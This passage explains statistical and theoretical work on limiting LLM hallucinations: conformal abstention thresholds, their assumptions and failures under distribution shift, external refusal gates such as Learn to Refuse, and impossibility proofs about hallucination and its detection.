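Some guarantees instead limit the error rate, which is the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly. A system that answers 100 of 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong has an error rate of 5% but a risk of 50%, because half of the answers it gives are wrong.

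### How conformal abstention sets the threshold

Conformal abstention chooses λ in a way that comes with a proof about the error rate. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* and tested it on Google's Gemini Pro. The method has five steps:

1. Collect *n* questions with known answers, called the calibration set.
2. Have the model answer each question, then grade the answer and compute its confidence score.
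3. For each possible threshold, count *W*, the number of wrong answers that would reach the user.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which (*W* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no higher than the limit, α.
5. Answer future questions that score at or above this threshold, and decline the rest.

With 999 calibration questions and a limit of 5%, the threshold can let through at most 49 wrong answers, because (49 + 1)/1,000 = 5%. In the invented example below, the score is how many of ten extra answers match the model's main answer.

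| Matches required | Answered | Wrong answers let through | (*W* + 1)/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 700 | 96 | 9.7% |
| 8 | 620 | 68 | 6.9% |
| 9 | 530 | 49 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 400 | 25 | 2.6% |

The developer would require nine matches. The system would then answer 530 of the 999 questions and get 49 of those wrong, a risk of 9.2%. The 5% limit applies to the error rate, so about one answer in eleven would still be wrong.

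To see why the rule works, add the next user's question to the calibration set, making 1,000 questions. The extra 1 in the formula assumes the worst, that the system will answer the new question wrongly. Even then, at most 50 of the 1,000 questions would get wrong answers. If nothing distinguishes the new question from the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so its chance of being one of those 50 is at most 5%. (The full proof also allows for the threshold depending on which 999 questions the developer happened to have.)

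The extra 1 matters most when the calibration set is small. With 10 questions and a limit of 10%, it rules out any threshold that lets through even one wrong answer. On TriviaQA, with a score based on matching answers, this kept the average error rate to 8.9%. Without the extra 1, the rate was 12.8%, above the limit.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof requires the calibration questions and future questions to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. In practice, users must keep asking the same kinds of question in the same proportions. A developer who calibrates on questions about capitals gets no guarantee for questions about birthdays. A new version of the model also needs a new calibration, because its answers and scores will differ.

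The limit often fails when the questions change. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset, such as TriviaQA, and applied them to another, such as Natural Questions. The risk exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 transfers, and adjusting the threshold after each answer did not reduce the number of failures. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) reordered questions from a single test so that their difficulty changed over time. On grade-school maths problems with a 5% limit, standard conformal risk control had an error rate of 14.6% under one ordering and exceeded the limit in all ten runs.

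Feedback can restore the guarantee, but a system needs a lot of it. A monitor that learned the correct output for every input, including those it declined, stayed within the limit in all 16 of Kotte's transfers. Kotte also proved that no system can guarantee this under arbitrary changes if it learns the correct outputs only for the inputs it answers. The new method in *Conformal Selective Acting* also stayed within its limit in every reordered test. A public chatbot seldom gets reliable feedback even on the questions it answers.

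A guarantee also depends on grading answers correctly. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used a program to decide whether an answer matched the correct one. On Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place, they estimated that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured one. In that case, a guarantee of at most 5% errors would really be a guarantee of at most 10%. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, they estimated a difference of up to 1 point.

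Finally, the guarantee holds only on average across questions. Suppose 100 of the 999 calibration questions are about drug doses for pets, and all 49 wrong answers are among them. The system meets its 5% limit but gives a wrong dose in answer to about half of the pet questions. A developer could calibrate separately on drug questions, but would need enough labelled examples of them and a reliable way to recognise new ones.

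The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. Stricter versions add a larger safety margin so that the limit holds for, say, 95% of calibration sets, but they need more data or make the model decline more questions.

### How much the system has to decline

A model needs a good confidence score to meet the limit without declining too often. The table shows how three scores performed with the largest calibration sets that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used.

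| Score | TriviaQA, 10% limit: declined | Wrong | Temporal Sequences, 5% limit: declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 54% | 6.2% | 61% | 3.8% |
| Number of matching answers | 100% | 0% | 41% | 1.5% |
| Expected number of matches | 65% | 7.1% | 33% | 3.5% |

(Both the declined and the wrong figures are shares of all questions. The expected number of matches uses the model's own probabilities for how many answers match.)

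On TriviaQA, scoring each answer by how many of ten extra answers matched it led the system to decline every question, which satisfied the guarantee but made the system useless. Even requiring all ten to match let through too many errors. The model often repeated the same wrong answer, and no threshold on the match count could separate those errors from correct answers.

Even a perfect score cannot avoid some refusals. Suppose a model would get a share μ of questions wrong if it answered all of them, and the developer wants a risk of at most α. The best possible score would withhold only wrong answers. Kotte shows that the system must still decline at least

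(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of all questions. Five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters got an average of 44.1% wrong on TriviaQA. For a risk of 10%, a system with that error rate has to decline at least 37.9% of the questions. Out of 1,000, it would withhold 379 of the 441 wrong answers, leaving 62 errors among 621 answers. On Natural Questions, where the models got 80.4% wrong, the minimum is 78.2%.

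Indirect measures such as better training data or rewards can lower μ in this formula, which reduces the number of refusals a guaranteed system needs. The developer still has to find a score that identifies the remaining errors.

Real scores are far from perfect. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, task, score and risk limit (up to 20%). The most successful method certified only 80 of them, although none of those 80 exceeded its limit in testing. Most successes came from extracting data into a fixed format, a task on which the models rarely made mistakes, while the tasks that most needed a guarantee were the hardest to certify.

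A developer may also want to promise that the system will answer enough questions. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, call a guarantee that covers only risk "vacuously safe" if the system can satisfy it by declining nearly everything. They also require a minimum coverage, or share of questions answered. They study what happens when the mix of questions changes but the chance of error on any particular question does not. In that case, a developer needs labelled examples of the old questions to limit the risk and unlabelled examples of the new ones to check coverage.

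They prove that if the developer knows only a limit on how much more common any kind of question has become, no amount of data is enough to certify both promises in every case. In 1,024 simulated settings, their method certified 583 when given the exact change in the mix of questions, but only 8 when it had to estimate that change. None of the certificates was wrong. When they tried to certify a system moving from questions about Wikipedia passages to questions about news articles, the method could not support a certificate and issued none, so the developer had no guarantee.

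### Refusal gates outside the model

Other systems add a gate, a separate check that decides whether the model's answer reaches the user. The gate enforces a refusal even if the model would answer, but its decisions are only as reliable as the evidence it checks.

*Learn to Refuse* (Cao, 2023) describes a system that involves no training. It has a store of facts, which people can fill with verified knowledge, and its prompt instructs the model to use nothing else. For each question, the system retrieves the four closest facts. It answers only if the model judges them sufficient and at least one meets a closeness threshold of 0.75.

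In a small demonstration, the store held three facts: Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa, the capital of the United States is Washington, D.C., and DeepMind was founded in 2010. The system could name the painter of the Mona Lisa, but it declined to say where Leonardo was born. It also declined to name the capital of China, although the underlying model could certainly have done so.

The main test used 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions. A language model wrote the facts in the store for this test, and nobody verified them.

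| System | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo alone | 381 | 436 | 0 |
| Learn to Refuse without the numerical check | 484 | 294 | 39 |
| Learn to Refuse | 426 | 228 | 163 |

(The counts follow from published percentages.)

Most of the improvement came from better answers. Without the numerical check, the system gave 103 more right answers than the model alone while declining only 39 questions. Adding the check removed 66 wrong answers but also 58 right ones. On medical exam questions, the system declined 65%, yet its accuracy on the rest was only 1.6 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy on all of them.

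Cao also filled the store with correct answers to the TruthfulQA questions. The system answered 178 questions with a quarter of the answers stored and 658 with all of them stored. Refusal therefore depended on what was stored, as a developer would want. But even with every answer stored, 7% of the system's replies were wrong, and it would have been right on about a quarter of the questions it declined. Cao attributes the imperfect results to retrieval, which sometimes missed the relevant fact, and acknowledges that the system "cannot guarantee" answers free of hallucinations. The 0.75 threshold carries no statistical guarantee either, though a developer could calibrate it as in conformal abstention.

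Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combines an instruction to abstain with a gate that needs no store of facts. The gate computes

*S* = 1 − (*A* + *P* + *C*)/3

and blocks the answer if *S* is above 0.55. *A* is the agreement among three answers to the same question, *P* is how similar the answer remains when the question is reworded, and *C* is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the documents supplied with the question.

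Hintsanen tested three older OpenAI models on 50 questions. Ten could be answered from the supplied text. The models should have declined the other forty because the evidence was missing or contradictory, and some of these also included pressure to answer confidently. The hallucination rate here is the share of all 50 questions that a model either answered wrongly or answered when it should have declined.

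| Model | No intervention | Instruction only | Gate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

The combined system did very well, almost entirely because of the instruction. Adding the gate made no difference to the two newer models and prevented one error in GPT-3.5 Turbo. On its own, the gate let the two newer models answer 70% of the questions with contradictory sources. The models picked one source and repeated its claim consistently, so all three signals looked good. With the instruction, the newer models each declined one of the ten answerable questions.

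The gate was more useful on 100 TruthfulQA questions with no documents. When instructed to abstain, GPT-3.5 Turbo did so on only 62 of them, while the gate blocked all 100. But this test counted every answer as a hallucination, even a correct one. Without documents, *C* is always zero, so the gate blocks an answer unless *A* and *P* are both fairly high. The result shows that the gate can block answers, but not that it can identify which questions the model would have answered correctly. The combined system also needs about 22 model calls per question.

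### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue that no design could rule out hallucinations. They treat a language model as any program that returns an output for every input, and define a hallucination as any difference from a single correct output. Unlike the lower bound for pretrained models, their result does not depend on calibration or on gaps in the training data.

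The proof uses diagonalisation. It starts with a list of all the models in some class, including every stage of their training, and a list of all possible questions. It then defines the truth so that the correct answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. If the correct answer to each question instead differs from the answers of all the models listed up to that point, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

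The argument is valid, but its premises limit what it shows about chatbots. It defines the correct answers so that the models get them wrong, but facts such as birthdays and capitals do not depend on what a model will say. Suzuki and colleagues' reply that infinitely many errors can still have a negligible probability also applies. The argument also allows only one correct output per question, so "I don't know" usually counts as a hallucination. If an honest refusal never counted as one, the theorem would not apply to a program that always declines.

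A similar construction rules out an unconditional guarantee of appropriate refusal. For any system that prepares an answer to each question and then decides whether to give it, the prepared answer could be wrong whenever the system gives it and right whenever it declines. Every decision would then be a mistake, either a wrong answer or an over-refusal. Real facts are not arranged this way, but the example shows that any guarantee of the right decision on each question has to assume something about the facts.

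*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) takes the theorem to imply that models need external aids, such as document search or human review. An aid helps only if it brings in correct information that the model lacks. A model combined with a fixed database is still a program, so the proof applies to it too.

### Why a detector needs false examples

A gate would be easier to build if a program could learn to detect hallucinations from true text alone. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) proved in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that this is usually impossible. In their setting, a detector receives an endless list of true statements and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. It must eventually settle on the correct answer to whether the model ever produces a false one. This is exactly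 as hard as identifying the full set of true statements from examples, which earlier work had shown to be impossible for most collections of possible sets.

For example, imagine a hotel with an unknown, possibly infinite, number of rooms, and a model that claims every room number exists. If the hotel has ten rooms, the detector only ever reads that rooms 1 to 10 exist, and it must eventually conclude that the model hallucinates. In an infinite hotel, however, the list could repeat the first ten rooms until the detector reaches that conclusion, and only then mention room 11. It could repeat this trick forever, so the detector would never settle on the right verdict. (Karbasi and colleagues' own example, in which the true statements are the multiples of some number, does not work, because a detector could find the number by taking the greatest common divisor of the examples.)

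In the ten-room hotel example, a single statement labelled false, such as "room 11 exists", would show that the hotel has no more than ten rooms. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is always possible if the detector receives every statement labelled true or false, because it can wait until the model produces one labelled false.

This supports using labelled errors to train or calibrate a refusal system, as conformal abstention does with graded wrong answers from the model. It does not show that a practical detector will be reliable, because the proof assumes unlimited time and perfect labels that eventually cover every possible statement, including every possible birthday for every person. The verdict also applies to the model as a whole, so a gate cannot use it to decide which answer to withhold.

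The impossibility result is similarly narrow. A detector trained only on true statements might still catch most errors, and a system that declines everything outside a verified list does not need to recognize the true statements the list omits. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a detector needs, whether it can work when some labels are wrong, and whether it could at least tell if a model's hallucinations exceed a chosen density.
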